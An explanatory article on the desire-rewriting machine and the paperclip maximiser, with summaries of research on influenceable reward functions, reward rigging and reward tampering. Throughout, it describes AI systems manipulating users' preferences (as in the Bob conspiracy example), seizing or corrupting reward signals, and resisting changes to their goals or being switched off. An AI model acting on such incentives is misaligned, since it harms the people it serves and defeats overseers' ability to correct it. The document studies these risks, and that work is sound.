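# Machines that rewrite human wants to make them consistent, and the paperclip maximiser

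## The two thought experiments and the terms they use

The desire-rewriting machine and the paperclip maximiser are thought experiments about artificial intelligence (AI). Both imagine a machine far more capable than any human being, with one simple objective. In the first, the objective is to satisfy human desires, and the machine finds it easier to change those desires than to fulfil them. In the second, the objective is to make paperclips, and the machine turns the Earth, and then parts of space, into the means of making them. The paperclip example dates from 2003. The desire argument has earlier versions in fiction, but the one set out below comes from 2012. Writers who worry about advanced AI use both examples to argue that an objective that sounds harmless can lead to disaster. Some critics reply that a truly intelligent machine would know better than to act this way, and others that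 real AI systems do not work like this.

A few terms recur in both thought experiments. A *principal* is a person or group on whose behalf an AI system acts. A *utility function* is a rule that gives every outcome a number, with higher numbers for preferred outcomes. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, a person is indifferent between two outcomes with the same number. A *maximiser* is an agent that always picks the action with the highest expected score on its objective, meaning the average score over the possible results, weighted by their probabilities. If one more paperclip would raise the score even slightly, a maximiser takes the action that yields one more, however many paperclips it has already made.

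### A machine told to satisfy desires

The argument about desires comes from *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, a book chapter by Muehlhauser and Helm (2012), two staff members of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the dangers of advanced AI. They ask what would follow from programming various moral theories into a "machine superoptimizer", their name for a machine that is extremely good at achieving its goals, whatever those are, in a wide variety of environments. One of the theories is that the good consists in people getting what they desire. A machine with that goal could build and maintain a planet-wide utopia that caters to people's current preferences, or it could rewire human brains so that people reach maximal desire satisfaction while lying quietly on the ground. Muehlhauser and Helm think the machine would probably achieve its goal better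 by rewiring brains.

A desire counts as "satisfied" here only when the thing desired really happens, so believing that it has happened is not enough. A machine that kept everyone happy with false good news would therefore fail by its own standard. The rewired people are not deceived, because they want to lie on the ground and really are lying there.

Muehlhauser and Helm give two reasons why the machine would prefer to rewrite human wants. The first is that individual people have incoherent preferences. No world can satisfy preferences that contradict each other, so the machine does better to rewrite their source. The second is that different people's wants can conflict, even if each person's wants are consistent. If two candidates both want to win the same election, the machine can't satisfy both, however much power it has over the physical world. It could remove the conflict by making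 everybody want something that is easy to supply and that all can have at once.

The passage ends with a warning that Muehlhauser and Helm take from the philosopher David Chalmers, about an advanced AI that "ensures that our values are fulfilled by changing our values". The quotation is accurate except that Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, wrote "AI++", a label for a machine at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. Chalmers was comparing two ways to give a machine good values. Designers could have it value the fulfilment of human values, whatever those are, but this would let it succeed by changing what people value. They could avoid that problem by having it value things such as scientific progress, peace and justice directly, though people may then end up competing with it for the things that both want.

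In that passage, Chalmers describes a danger that arises for any machine whose score depends on whether people's values are fulfilled, even if those values are consistent and harmonious. He does not mention incoherence or conflict. The two reasons in Muehlhauser and Helm make this existing danger worse, because contradictions and conflicts lower the best score the machine can reach while leaving people alone.

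Muehlhauser and Helm introduce their argument with a fable. An unstoppably powerful genie announces that it will return in fifty years, when you must give it a set of consistent moral principles covering every possible situation. It will enforce them throughout the universe forever, with no exceptions and no second chance. If you have nothing ready, it will adopt the first coherent moral theory that anyone states to it. They call it the Golem Genie, after the creature of Jewish folklore that in some stories follows its instructions literally, for instance by polishing a dish until it is as thin as paper.

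Two properties make the genie dangerous, which Muehlhauser and Helm call *superpower* and *literalness*. Superpower means that it can reshape reality in unprecedented ways, and so reaches its goals by efficient methods that nobody expected. Literalness means that it recognises only precise specifications of rules and values, and acts in ways that violate common sense. If the genie is given the theory that pleasure is the only good, it harvests all available resources to fill the universe with copies of the smallest possible mind, each endlessly repeating the most pleasurable experience possible. If it is told to minimise human suffering, it finds a painless way to kill everyone. Muehlhauser and Helm next consider a machine that rewires human desires.

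The analogy between genie and machine holds only if the machine has both superpower and literalness. For superpower, Muehlhauser and Helm rely on predictions about self-replicating nanotechnology and much better computers. For literalness, they argue that common sense is a set of evolved human psychological adaptations, which an artificial mind need not have. They also think adding rules would not help much, because a machine would treat any rule outside its goals as an obstacle and try to get around it.

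A similar idea appeared earlier in fiction. Muehlhauser's (2012) chronology of early thinking about such risks lists Jack Williamson's novelette *With Folded Hands* (1947), in which machines with a directive "to serve and obey and guard men from harm" interfere with every part of human life and lobotomise the people who resist. The 2012 chapter adds a reason why a machine would operate on people who are not resisting.

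### What makes preferences incoherent

Preferences are *incoherent* when no single utility function can represent them. The simplest case is a circle, in which someone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. A utility function would have to score A above B and B above C, which puts A above C, but it would also have to score C above A. Whichever of the three a machine delivers, this person would rather have had another.

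Muehlhauser and Helm cite two classic findings as evidence that real people are incoherent. One comes from the economist Maurice Allais, who devised a pair of choices between gambles in 1953.

| Gamble | Chance of nothing | Chance of $1 million | Chance of $5 million |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1A | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| 1B | 1% | 89% | 10% |
| 2A | 89% | 11% | 0% |
| 2B | 90% | 0% | 10% |

Many people choose 1A, the certain million, over 1B, and many of the same people choose 2B over 2A. Each choice looks sensible. In the first pair, they give up a chance at a very large prize to avoid a 1% risk of ending up with nothing. In the second, they reason that a 10% chance and an 11% chance are nearly the same, so they may as well go for the larger prize.

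The trouble appears when one tries to find the utilities behind these choices. Write u(0), u(1) and u(5) for the utility of nothing, of $1 million and of $5 million. The standard theory of rational choice under risk requires a person to take the gamble with the higher expected utility. Preferring 1A to 1B then means:

u(1) > 0.89 u(1) + 0.10 u(5) + 0.01 u(0)

Subtracting 0.89 u(1) from both sides leaves 0.11 u(1) > 0.10 u(5) + 0.01 u(0). Preferring 2B to 2A means:

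0.10 u(5) + 0.90 u(0) > 0.11 u(1) + 0.89 u(0)

Subtracting 0.89 u(0) from both sides leaves 0.10 u(5) + 0.01 u(0) > 0.11 u(1), which is the reverse of the earlier result. No values of the three utilities satisfy both inequalities, however much the person cares about money.

The other finding is that wording alone can reverse a preference. In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, Tversky and Kahneman (1981) write that rational choice requires a preference between options not to reverse when only the description changes. They tested this by asking people to imagine that the United States was preparing for a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. Under Program A, 200 people will be saved. Under Program B, there is a one-third probability that all 600 will be saved and a two-thirds probability that nobody will. Program A was chosen by 72% and Program B by 28%. A second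 group read about the same programs in terms of deaths. Under the first, 400 people will die, and under the second, there is a one-third probability that nobody will die and a two-thirds probability that 600 will. The majority of this group chose the gamble, although saving 200 of 600 people is the same outcome as losing 400. Tversky and Kahneman found similar reversals in choices about money, some of which involved real payments.

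The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Descriptive Decision Theory* (2017) describes many experiments in psychology and economics, from the mid-1960s on, that cast further doubt on expected utility as an account of how people actually choose.

Still, the examples do not support the claim about machines equally well. A machine can satisfy the Allais chooser by handing over 1A in the first choice and 2B in the second. It cannot work out utilities for the three prizes and use them to predict what the person would want from a new gamble, but that is a problem with its model of the person and gives it no obvious reason to operate on anyone's brain. The disease problem supports the claim better, because only one programme can go ahead, and whichever it is, most people preferred the other under one of the wordings. Circular preferences have the same effect. But the disease problem also suggests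 that neurosurgery may be unnecessary, since a machine that controls how people hear about their options already controls much of what they prefer.

Muehlhauser and Helm think human values can still serve as a guide despite being incoherent. They recommend research on *value extrapolation*, which means working out what people would want if they knew more and had reflected, and making that the goal.

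### The paperclip maximiser

The paperclip maximiser does not depend on this psychology, because its objective does not include human wants. Most later writers cite the version by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, which takes up two sentences of his six-page paper *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003). The paper is about superintelligence, which Bostrom defines as an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field.

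The first of the two sentences comes in a list of ways superintelligence would differ from other technologies. Bostrom thinks it "perfectly possible" for a superintelligence to have a single, completely arbitrary goal, such as making as many paperclips as possible, and to resist with all its might any attempt to change that goal. This is an early statement of what he later named the *orthogonality thesis*, the claim that nearly any level of intelligence can be combined with nearly any final goal.

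Later in the paper, Bostrom gives an argument that accounts for this resistance. An agent judges its options by the goals it has at the time. If its top goal is X, and turning itself into an agent that wants Y would make X less likely, then it has a reason not to change. Bostrom uses this argument to reassure readers that a superintelligence that starts out friendly to people will not deliberately stop being friendly. But the reasoning works for any top goal. A machine that wants paperclips would avoid changing its goal because the change would lead to fewer paperclips. Bostrom restricts the argument to machines with a clearly identified top goal. He doubts that it applies to human beings, whose drives and ideals compete and who may have no top goal.

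The other sentence describes the disaster. Bostrom is listing ways designers could fail to give a superintelligence philanthropic goals. They might build it to serve only a small group, or a well-meaning team of programmers might "make a big mistake in designing its goal system" and produce a superintelligence whose top goal is to make paperclips. It would then start transforming "first all of earth and then increasing portions of space into paperclip manufacturing facilities". People would die because they and everything they depend on are useful material. Bostrom leaves that step implicit. The general claim behind it, that agents with very different goals will seek the same means, later became known as *instrumental convergence*.

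In the next sentence, which receives much less attention, Bostrom writes that the same kind of mistake could, more subtly, bring about a "false utopia", which we might now judge desirable but in which things essential to human flourishing have been irreversibly lost. He gives no example. A world of contented people lying on the ground probably wouldn't qualify, since hardly anyone today would judge it desirable, but a gentler adjustment of human wants might. He also lists fine-grained control of human mood, emotion and motivation among the technologies that a superintelligence would be likely to develop. The paper that made the paperclip example famous therefore already contained most of the ideas needed for the argument about desires.

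Many retellings add a factory. In *The Misfit Prodigy*, a book chapter about Bostrom and his institute, Ough (2025) describes him imagining a system "tasked with improving the output of a paperclip factory". In Bostrom's paper, the goal results from a botched design. The paper includes no such task or factory, and it does not say that anybody wanted paperclips.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher and co-founder of MIRI, argues that a superintelligent mind could have such a pointless aim, though the idea seems contradictory to many people. In MIRI's podcast transcript *Sam Harris and Eliezer Yudkowsky on “AI: Racing Toward the Brink”* (2018), he lists two factual questions: how many paperclips result from a given policy, and which policy leads to a very large number of them. A system that keeps answering these questions and acting on the answers is a paperclip maximiser, and it can do this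 without judging whether paperclips are worth having.

### Who thought of it first, and two different lessons

Yudkowsky may have used the paperclip example before Bostrom. On 11 March 2003 he mentioned, in passing and without explanation, "pure computational intelligence devoted to manufacturing an infinite number of paperclips" on the Extropians mailing list, a forum for people who hoped to extend human life and abilities by technology. Bostrom presented his paper at a conference in Baden-Baden at the end of July and put it online within days. But authors usually submit conference papers months in advance, so he may well have written his two sentences before March. The two men knew each other's work. Bostrom's paper cites Yudkowsky on other matters but credits nobody for the paperclips.

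Neither the participants nor their followers have settled who originated the example. When the podcast's host, Sam Harris, asked, Yudkowsky said "As far as I know, it's me" and then, according to MIRI's transcript, added that it could still be Bostrom. In 2023 he offered $200 to anyone who could find an earlier message of his on the subject, and searches of the likely archives have turned up nothing before March 2003. On the wiki of LessWrong, an online forum that Yudkowsky founded, successive versions of *Paperclip Maximizer* credit Bostrom, then conversations between the two men, then Yudkowsky alone. The post of March 2003 is the earliest known mention, but its author may not have had the idea first.

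The dispute matters because Bostrom and Yudkowsky meant different things by the paperclip maximiser. In Bostrom's text, the error lies in the design of the goal system, and readers have mostly taken it as a warning that designers may choose the wrong goal. Yudkowsky recalls making a different point, in reply to somebody who had argued that we should not constrain minds smarter than ours because whatever they created would surely be worthwhile. He answered that he feared a machine with a "randomly rolled utility function" that happened to reach its maximum with a tiny molecular shape resembling a paperclip. In this version, nobody asks for paperclips, and the machine may never make ordinary ones. The word stands for anything that would be worthless even to an observer with very broad sympathies.

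He therefore regards the factory version as a distortion. He argues that the first machine of general intelligence will come out of a research laboratory, and that the people there "are not dumb enough" to tell it to make paperclips. He is concerned with the technical difficulty of getting a chosen goal into a machine, keeping it there and having the machine carry it out. If that fails, the machine ends up with a goal that nobody chose. LessWrong's *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly “Paperclip maximizer”)* calls choosing the wrong goal a failure of *outer alignment*, and ending up with an unchosen goal a failure of *inner alignment*. LessWrong's editors renamed the machine a "squiggle maximizer" to stop people thinking of office supplies.

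Yudkowsky gave his account of what he originally meant fifteen years later, and the surviving post from March 2003 is too brief to confirm it. The distinction is useful whoever drew it first, because the two failures call for different remedies. Designers can reduce the danger of a badly chosen goal by choosing more carefully, but even a perfect statement of what people want is no protection if training can produce a goal that nobody chose.

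Muehlhauser and Helm repeat an old, probably apocryphal story about military image recognition that shows how this could happen. The army trained a neural network to spot tanks among trees. It did very well on the photographs it had, but failed on new ones. The photographs with tanks had been taken on sunny days and those without on cloudy days. The army had asked for the right thing, but the network had learned to recognise the weather, which also fit the examples.

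### Reward, and what it changes in both stories

Muehlhauser and Helm's machine has a utility function over states of the world, and so does the paperclip maximiser on the usual reading. Much of the training of present AI systems works with something else. *Reward* is the number that a learning system receives as feedback and that its training pushes it to increase. The difference is easiest to see side by side. Let w stand for a possible way the world could turn out, U(w) for its utility, and r₁, r₂ and so on for the rewards that arrive over time:

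- A utility maximiser picks the action with the highest value of Σ P(w | action) × U(w), summed over all the w.
- A reward maximiser picks the action with the highest expected value of r₁ + r₂ + r₃ + …

The utility function takes the state of the world as its input. Rewards are numbers that reach the learner through a channel such as a sensor, a rating form or a few lines of code, and their sum is the same however they were produced.

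Muehlhauser and Helm say in a footnote that they do not have reward maximisers in mind. Such an agent may hijack its own reward. Researchers call this *wireheading*, after experiments in which animals stimulated their brains' pleasure centres through a wire. Muehlhauser and Helm also suspect that such an agent could never become superintelligent, because it has no model of itself and so cannot protect or improve its own hardware. Another footnote refers to an argument that reinforcement learners, the standard kind of reward-driven system, cannot have goals about the state of the world.

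The paperclip story changes if the machine maximises reward instead of paperclips. A machine that values actual paperclips gains nothing by tampering with the device that counts them, since a false count adds no paperclips to the world. But a machine that earns a point for each paperclip the device registers does best to seize the device, and after that it has no reason to make more paperclips, let alone fill the universe with them. It would still be unsafe, because it would have reason to stop anyone from disconnecting it or correcting the count.

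The story about desires changes more. Suppose that the reward is the rating people give when the machine asks how satisfied they are. The machine can raise the rating by helping people, by flattering or misleading them, by altering the record of the ratings, or by changing what they want to something easier to supply. Muehlhauser and Helm ruled out deception by defining satisfaction as the desired thing really happening, but this machine could use it. Incoherence becomes much less of a problem, because a person whose preferences run in a circle still gives a rating each time the machine asks, and a machine that seeks only high ratings never has to reconcile one answer with another. It therefore has no reason to make people's preferences consistent, though it may have plenty of reason to make people easy to please.

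A further complication, which returns to Yudkowsky's point, is that a system shaped by reward need not pursue reward. Training strengthens whatever behaviour scored well, so the resulting machine may aim to satisfy people, to get high ratings, or to achieve something that merely accompanied high ratings during training. It may also have no stable aim. These possibilities can be very hard to tell apart during training, because machines of all these kinds score well.

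## The case that a satisfaction-maximising machine would rewrite what people want

Muehlhauser and Helm made their argument about desires in a few sentences and left several assumptions unstated. Written out in full, it has six premises:

1. The machine takes whichever action has the highest expected score.
2. The score measures how well people's desires are satisfied, which means that the things they desire really happen.
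3. The desires that count are the ones people have after the machine has acted.
4. The machine can change what people desire.
5. Some set of desires that it could give people would score higher, even after subtracting the cost of the change, than anything it can do for the desires they have now.
6. Nothing else in the objective counts against changing people.

If all six premises hold, the machine changes what people desire. The thought experiment stipulates that the machine is a maximiser with a single objective, and its enormous power makes premises 4 and 5 easy to grant. Premise 3, a choice about how to score satisfaction, matters most. Suppose someone wants to write novels, and the machine makes them want to lie on the ground instead. The machine's powers and the person's brain are the same whichever desires count. But the machine gets a perfect score if the desires the person ends up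 with count, and fails badly if the ones they started with do, since they have written no novels.

Muehlhauser and Helm never state premise 3, but people lying on the ground have "maximal desire satisfaction" only if satisfaction is measured against their new desires. A designer might also adopt the premise without noticing, because the obvious way to find out whether people are satisfied is to ask them or watch what they do, and by then the machine has already acted on them. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) makes a similar point about present AI systems. People form some of their preferences while using a system, so the system helps produce the signals it is supposed to optimise. Measuring how well preferences are satisfied then can't distinguish a system that respects people from one that has shaped what they want.

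### A person whose wishes run in a circle

In the earlier example, a person prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. No ranking satisfies all three preferences, so a machine can satisfy at most two. The ranking A, B, C, for example, satisfies the first two but not the preference for C over A.

Now let the machine reverse one wish. If the person comes to prefer A to C, the order A, B, C honours everything they want, and the score rises from two out of three to three out of three. Reversing either of the other wishes works just as well:

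| Wish that the machine reverses | Ranking that then honours all three wishes | Option at the top |
| --- | --- | --- |
| C over A | A, B, C | A |
| A over B | B, C, A | B |
| B over C | C, A, B | C |

If a person prefers a villa to a bungalow, the bungalow to a tent, and the tent to the villa, reversing any one of these preferences would make them consistent. The contradiction gives the machine no reason to choose one edit over another, but the cost of the options may. The machine saves most by reversing the preference for the bungalow over the tent, because the person then ranks the tent, the cheapest option, first.

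The example illustrates a general fact stated by Hibbard (2014) in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*. A utility function can express any preferences that are complete, meaning that they rank every pair of outcomes, and transitive, meaning that someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Preferences that lack either property do not support the choice of a most preferred outcome. A machine faced with such preferences could still leave the person alone and follow one of the rankings that honour two wishes, but it would get a lower score, so Premise 1 is needed to rule this out.

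The result also depends on how the machine counts. If it scores the share of wishes that it honours, it could delete two of the three and honour the one that is left. If it scores the total number, it would do better by giving people many trivial wishes and granting them all. Muehlhauser and Helm do not specify a rule, but their example of people lying on the ground fits scoring by share better than scoring by total.

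### Consistent desires that cost too much

The machine can have a reason to change what people want even if nobody's desires conflict with each other or with anyone else's. Suppose it has 1,000 units of resources and serves 100 people, each with one desire that takes 50 units to satisfy. It can satisfy only 20 of them. But if it can use 4 units to replace a person's desire with one that takes 1 unit to satisfy, it can satisfy all 100 people with 500 units and have half its resources left over. This is an *influence incentive*, which exists when an AI scores higher by changing what people want. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) describes the same incentive in recommender systems, the programs that choose what to show people online, which gain by shifting users towards preferences that are easier to satisfy.

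A very powerful machine with plenty of everything would have less incentive to edit people's desires, but it would still have some unless it could reach the highest possible score with certainty. With 5,000 units, it could satisfy all 100 people as they are, so editing them would not raise a simple count of satisfied people. But a maximiser works with expected scores, and it can usually use spare resources to make it slightly more likely that everyone stays satisfied. Giving people desires that take fewer resources to satisfy would leave more for this purpose.

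When wants contradict or conflict with each other, no amount of resources can satisfy them all. If two of the 100 people are rival candidates who both want to win, the score cannot rise above 99 unless the machine changes what one of them wants.

Contradictions in people's desires also provide a justification for changing them. Few people would agree to have their desires replaced just because they were hard to satisfy, but many might accept help in resolving contradictions, and designers might approve such help in advance. As the villa and the tent show, though, there is often more than one way to resolve a contradiction, and the machine has a reason to pick the one that leaves people easiest to satisfy.

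### Bob and the conspiracy theories

Carroll, Foote and colleagues formalise this incentive mathematically in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024). In one of their informal examples, Alice asks her AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. The assistant was rewarded in training for her future satisfaction, and it has learned that soothing her worries about health satisfies her more than encouraging good habits. Alice ends up eating badly and feeling truly satisfied, though this outcome might have horrified her when she made the request.

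The usual mathematical model of learning from reward is a Markov decision process, or MDP. It has a set of states S, a set of actions A, a transition function T that gives the probability of each next state, and a reward function R that scores each step. The system looks for a policy (a rule for choosing actions) that maximises the expected sum of rewards over a horizon of H steps. A single reward function represents what the person wants, so the model cannot represent a change of mind.

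A *Dynamic Reward MDP* removes this restriction. It consists of:

- a set of states S and a set of actions A, as before;
- a set Θ of cognitive states θ that the person could be in, where a cognitive state covers anything that affects the person's evaluations, including preferences, beliefs and emotions;
- a transition function T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a), which gives the probability of each next state of the world and of the person after action a;
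- a reward function R_θ(s, a, s′) for every cognitive state θ.

The same event can now receive different scores from the same person at different times, so the designer has to decide whose evaluation counts at each step. One option is the *real-time reward* objective, which scores each step by the cognitive state that the person is in at that step:

U = Σ R_θₜ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁), summed from t = 0 to H − 1

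This is premise 3 spread over time. An action at step t can change the person's cognitive state at step t + 1, and therefore the standard used to judge everything afterwards. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained on cumulative reward already use this objective implicitly, because the reward at each step is usually a click or other sign of engagement from the user as they are at that moment.

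Their main example has one user, Bob, and a system with two possible actions. It can show Bob conspiracy theories, which turns him into a conspiracy theorist or keeps him one, or it can do nothing, which leaves him in his natural state or returns him to it. Bob's evaluations depend on his state:

| Bob's cognitive state | Reward if the system does nothing | Reward if it shows conspiracy theories |
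| --- | --- | --- |
| Natural | 10 | −100 |
| Conspiracy theorist | −100 | 100 |

Bob starts in his natural state. If the system does nothing for H steps, it collects 10H. If it shows him conspiracy theories at every step, it loses 100 the first time, because the natural Bob hates them, and then gains 100 at each of the other H − 1 steps. The total is 100H − 200, which is more than 10H when H is 3 or more.

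| Horizon | Always do nothing | Always show conspiracy theories |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 step | 10 | −100 |
| 2 steps | 20 | 0 |
| 3 steps | 30 | 100 |
| 10 steps | 100 | 800 |

Both versions of Bob are consistent. The natural Bob would want the system to withhold conspiracy theories even if he came to believe in them, and the converted Bob would want to see them even if he stopped believing. If the natural Bob's evaluations were used at every step, ten steps of conspiracy theories would score −1,000 instead of 800.

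The system can give Bob what he likes at every step both before and after his conversion, but the converted Bob scores it 100 instead of 10. Serving him takes no fewer resources than before, whereas a person who wants a tent is cheaper to house. People can therefore become "easier to satisfy" by becoming more enthusiastic, which gives the machine another reason to change people whose wants are already easy to meet.

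Carroll and colleagues also prove a more general result for cases where a person has two possible cognitive states and one particular action moves them permanently from the first to the second. If the best average reward per step is higher after the change than without it, a system that maximises real-time reward will cause the change whenever its horizon is long enough. Any reward lost in making the change is lost once, while the gain recurs at every later step. A short horizon gives only partial protection. Clickbait, for instance, can increase engagement immediately, though it later leaves users disillusioned with the recommendations.

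A defender of the real-time objective could say that if the numbers are right, Bob is better off. The sum already includes his initial objection as a loss of 100, and his later enthusiasm outweighs it. Carroll and colleagues answer that this makes two assumptions that philosophers and economists dispute: that one can add up a person's welfare moment by moment, and that 100 from the converted Bob measures the same thing as 10 from the natural Bob. Letting the natural Bob object more strongly would not protect him. If he changed his −100 to −1,000, the converted Bob could raise his own marks in reply, and so on without end.

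This answer shows that the high score does not prove that the system has helped Bob, but the score does not prove that the system has harmed him either. Carroll and colleagues give a second example with identical mathematics. Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone, and doesn't want her AI personal trainer to nudge her to exercise. Once she has exercised, she is glad of the nudge and wants more of them, even when she is tired. Many people would think that the trainer did well. The model predicts when a machine will change people, but someone still has to judge whether the change is acceptable. The paper also compares seven other objectives and finds that each either allows unwanted influence or makes the system too cautious.

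### When the machine has to learn what people want

Carroll and colleagues assume that the system already knows how Bob would evaluate everything in each state. A real machine would have to learn this, which gives it another way to end up with an easier target. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies agents that learn their objective from people while already acting on it.

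In their model, a learning process is a rule that takes the complete history h of the agent's actions and observations and gives a probability P(R | h) to each possible reward function R. The agent tries to score well on whichever reward function it ends up with. Its own actions are part of the history, so it may be able to affect which one that is. Armstrong and colleagues define two properties:

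- A learning process is *riggable* if the agent's choice of policy changes the reward function that it expects to learn, meaning the average of the candidates weighted by their probabilities. The agent can then push the result towards an objective that is easier to satisfy.
- A learning process is *uninfluenceable* if the answer depends only on facts about the environment that the agent cannot alter. Writing μ for a possible environment, P(R | h) = Σ P(R | μ) × P(μ | h), summed over all the μ. The agent's actions can help it to work out which environment it is in, but they have no effect on which reward function goes with each environment.

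Their running example is a child who asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and treats the answer as final. Banking is the easier career to succeed in and gives a reward of 10, while medicine gives a reward of 1. Whether the child can manipulate the process depends on what the parents would say:

| What the parents would say | What the child achieves by choosing whom to ask | Kind of process |
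| --- | --- | --- |
| They agree, with equal chances of "banker" and "doctor" | Nothing, since either parent gives the same answer | Uninfluenceable |
| The mother says "banker" and the father says "doctor" | The child decides the career | Riggable |
| Each is equally likely to say either, independently of the other | The choice matters if they disagree, but the odds stay at 50–50 | Unriggable but influenceable |

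If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", asking them teaches the child nothing. A child who maximises reward asks the mother and collects 10 points instead of 1. The child would ask her even if doing so meant losing 1 point whichever career turned out to be right, because 10 − 1 = 9 is still more than the 1 point that comes with the father's answer. Yet given either career, the child would do better to avoid that loss. The machine in the thought experiment does much the same when it spends resources on rewiring people so that their desires are easier to satisfy.

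Armstrong and colleagues also trained simple simulated agents on a version of this problem. An agent started on a small grid with money one square north, a stethoscope one square south, the father one square west and the mother two squares east. When both parents would have said "doctor", the agent learned to ask neither of them. As long as it hadn't asked, it treated the two careers as equally likely to be right, so it went for the money and scored 4.9 by its own measure. Under the reward function that either parent would have given it, it scored −0.1. An agent that instead used the answer the mother would have given went for the stethoscope and scored 0.9. A machine can therefore score higher by avoiding questions about what people want, as well as by changing the answers.

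Fixing the odds is not enough to prevent manipulation, as the paper's chess example shows. A coin flip determines which side the agent plays. On heads it plays white and gets a point if white wins, and on tails it plays black and gets a point if black wins. Before the flip, the agent may swap the two reward functions but not the sides. Whether or not it swaps them, it has a 50% chance of getting the reward for a white win, so the process is unriggable. But if it swaps them, it gets its point for losing, whichever side it plays. Losing on purpose is much easier than winning, so the agent makes the swap.

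Letting people correct the machine whenever it misunderstands them may not prevent this. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that a learning process that people can modify while it is running will almost certainly be riggable, because the machine can influence the people who modify it. They propose basing the objective on what people would have said if the machine had followed some harmless default policy.

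A machine that treats human preferences as fixed facts may still change them in practice. In *Heroin model*, an online post on this problem, an AI can either force heroin on a person or leave them alone. If it forces the drug on them, the person desperately seeks more, and otherwise they moderately avoid it. One preference the AI considers, which the person might have had all along, is to want heroin strongly if it is forced on them and to want mildly to avoid it otherwise. This fits the behaviour exactly, and an AI that accepts it can satisfy a strong preference by forcing the drug, but only a mild one by refraining. It would not count this as changing what the person wants. The result depends on how the AI interprets behaviour, since desperate seeking could also be a sign that the person is miserable without the drug. An AI that interpreted it that way would have no reason to force heroin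 on anyone.

### Seizing the signal, corrupting the feedback or editing people

A machine that maximises reward has other ways to raise its score without doing what people wanted. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, ask when an agent would have a reason to interfere with the process that produces its reward. In their terms, it has an *instrumental goal* to bring about an event if it is able to do so and the event would increase the reward it observes. They describe several kinds of *reward tampering*:

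- In wireheading, the agent alters the program that calculates its reward, or the program's output.
- In feedback tampering, it interferes with the way people train or update that program.
- In input tampering, it leaves the program alone but gives it false information, as when a self-driving car exploits a fault in its GPS receiver to appear to have arrived.

They illustrate these with a small grid in which an agent can push rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The designers want diamonds, but the reward program at first mistakenly rewards rocks. A user will correct the mistake if the agent visits them. The agent can also step on special tiles that switch the value of a rock or a diamond between −1 and +1. The best strategy for a reward maximiser is to set both values to +1 and push everything into the goal area. In another version, the agent can in effect tape small pictures of diamonds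 to its camera lens. It gets the most reward by filling its view with these pictures and then walking to the goal area.

When the reward comes from human ratings, people are part of the process that produces it. Hibbard calls tampering with them "corrupting the reward generator". Learning and tampering can be hard to tell apart. *Rigging is a form of wireheading* gives the example of a program that is rewarded for admitting authorised users to the private parts of an online forum. It checks authorisation by asking for a password, so it can get more reward by telling people the password first. *Comparing reward learning reward tampering formalisms* shows how to translate between the models used by Everitt and colleagues and by Armstrong and colleagues, which suggests that the two models describe much the same problem.

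Editing people's desires nevertheless differs from the other routes in an important way, because the ratings remain honest:

| Route | Do the ratings match what people want? | What could expose it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Seizing the reward signal | They no longer matter | Inspecting the program and the hardware |
| Corrupting the feedback, for instance by deceiving people or altering records | No | Checking the ratings against the facts and against what informed people say |
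| Editing desires | Yes | Comparing people's wants with their earlier wants |

The machine that Muehlhauser and Helm describe gains nothing from false ratings, so it will edit people whenever that is easier than giving them what they already want. For a reward maximiser, editing people also has to be easier than cheating, and often it won't be, because changing one number in a computer takes far less work than changing billions of minds. Cheating can be easier still if the machine grades its own work. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) describes an agent that writes summaries and can raise its reward either by writing better ones or by taking control of the grading process. If the agent can give itself full marks, it doesn't need to change its readers' taste.

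A reward maximiser seems to have the strongest incentive to edit people when designers have protected the reward program well and check that the ratings are honest, because these measures block easier ways to cheat and leave people as the part of the process that is easiest to change. Everitt and colleagues do not expect isolation or encryption to hold indefinitely, because a sufficiently capable agent may find ways around most defences. If they are right, an extremely powerful reward maximiser would probably take control of its reward signal, and a weaker one would be more likely to edit people. This is almost the reverse of the thought experiment, in which the machine rewrites human desires because it is so powerful.

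A system that talks to its users every day, or chooses what they read, can influence them in the course of its ordinary work, and one change can raise every later rating, as in the calculation for Bob. Everitt and colleagues mention the hypothesis that social media algorithms already influence users' emotions to get more "likes". They add that if this is true and the intended task is to provide useful content, present systems are already tampering with their reward.

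The routes can also work together. A machine that has taken control of its reward signal still has to keep people from switching it off or repairing the program, and people who have come to like what it does are less likely to try. It might therefore edit people's desires to protect its reward, even though that reward no longer depends on anyone's satisfaction.

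## The case that one simple goal is enough to produce ruthless action

The paperclip maximiser has no influence incentive, because its score does not depend on what anybody wants. People matter to it only through their effect on the number of paperclips. The case that it would still destroy them rests on two general claims about intelligent agents and on arithmetic about how a maximiser divides limited resources. The AI researcher Stephen Omohundro made an early version of the argument in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), warning that systems with harmless goals can behave in harmful ways unless their designers take care. Bostrom named the two claims the orthogonality thesis and the instrumental convergence thesis in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012).

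### Intelligence does not settle the goal

According to the orthogonality thesis, an agent with nearly any level of intelligence could have nearly any final goal, meaning a goal it pursues for its own sake. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean roughly skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends. A planner needs a way to rank outcomes, but it can search for plans just as well if someone makes it rank them by the number of paperclips instead of the number of cured patients.

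On this definition the thesis is hard to deny, and people who find it absurd often use "intelligence" in a broader sense. Bostrom borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who imagined a man who cares about his future pain except when it will fall on a Tuesday. The man would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache on Wednesday. Parfit thought this irrational, but the man could still be very good at arranging for his suffering to fall on Tuesdays. Similarly, even if there are moral truths that every fully rational being would act on, a machine could lack the ability to grasp them and still plan very well.

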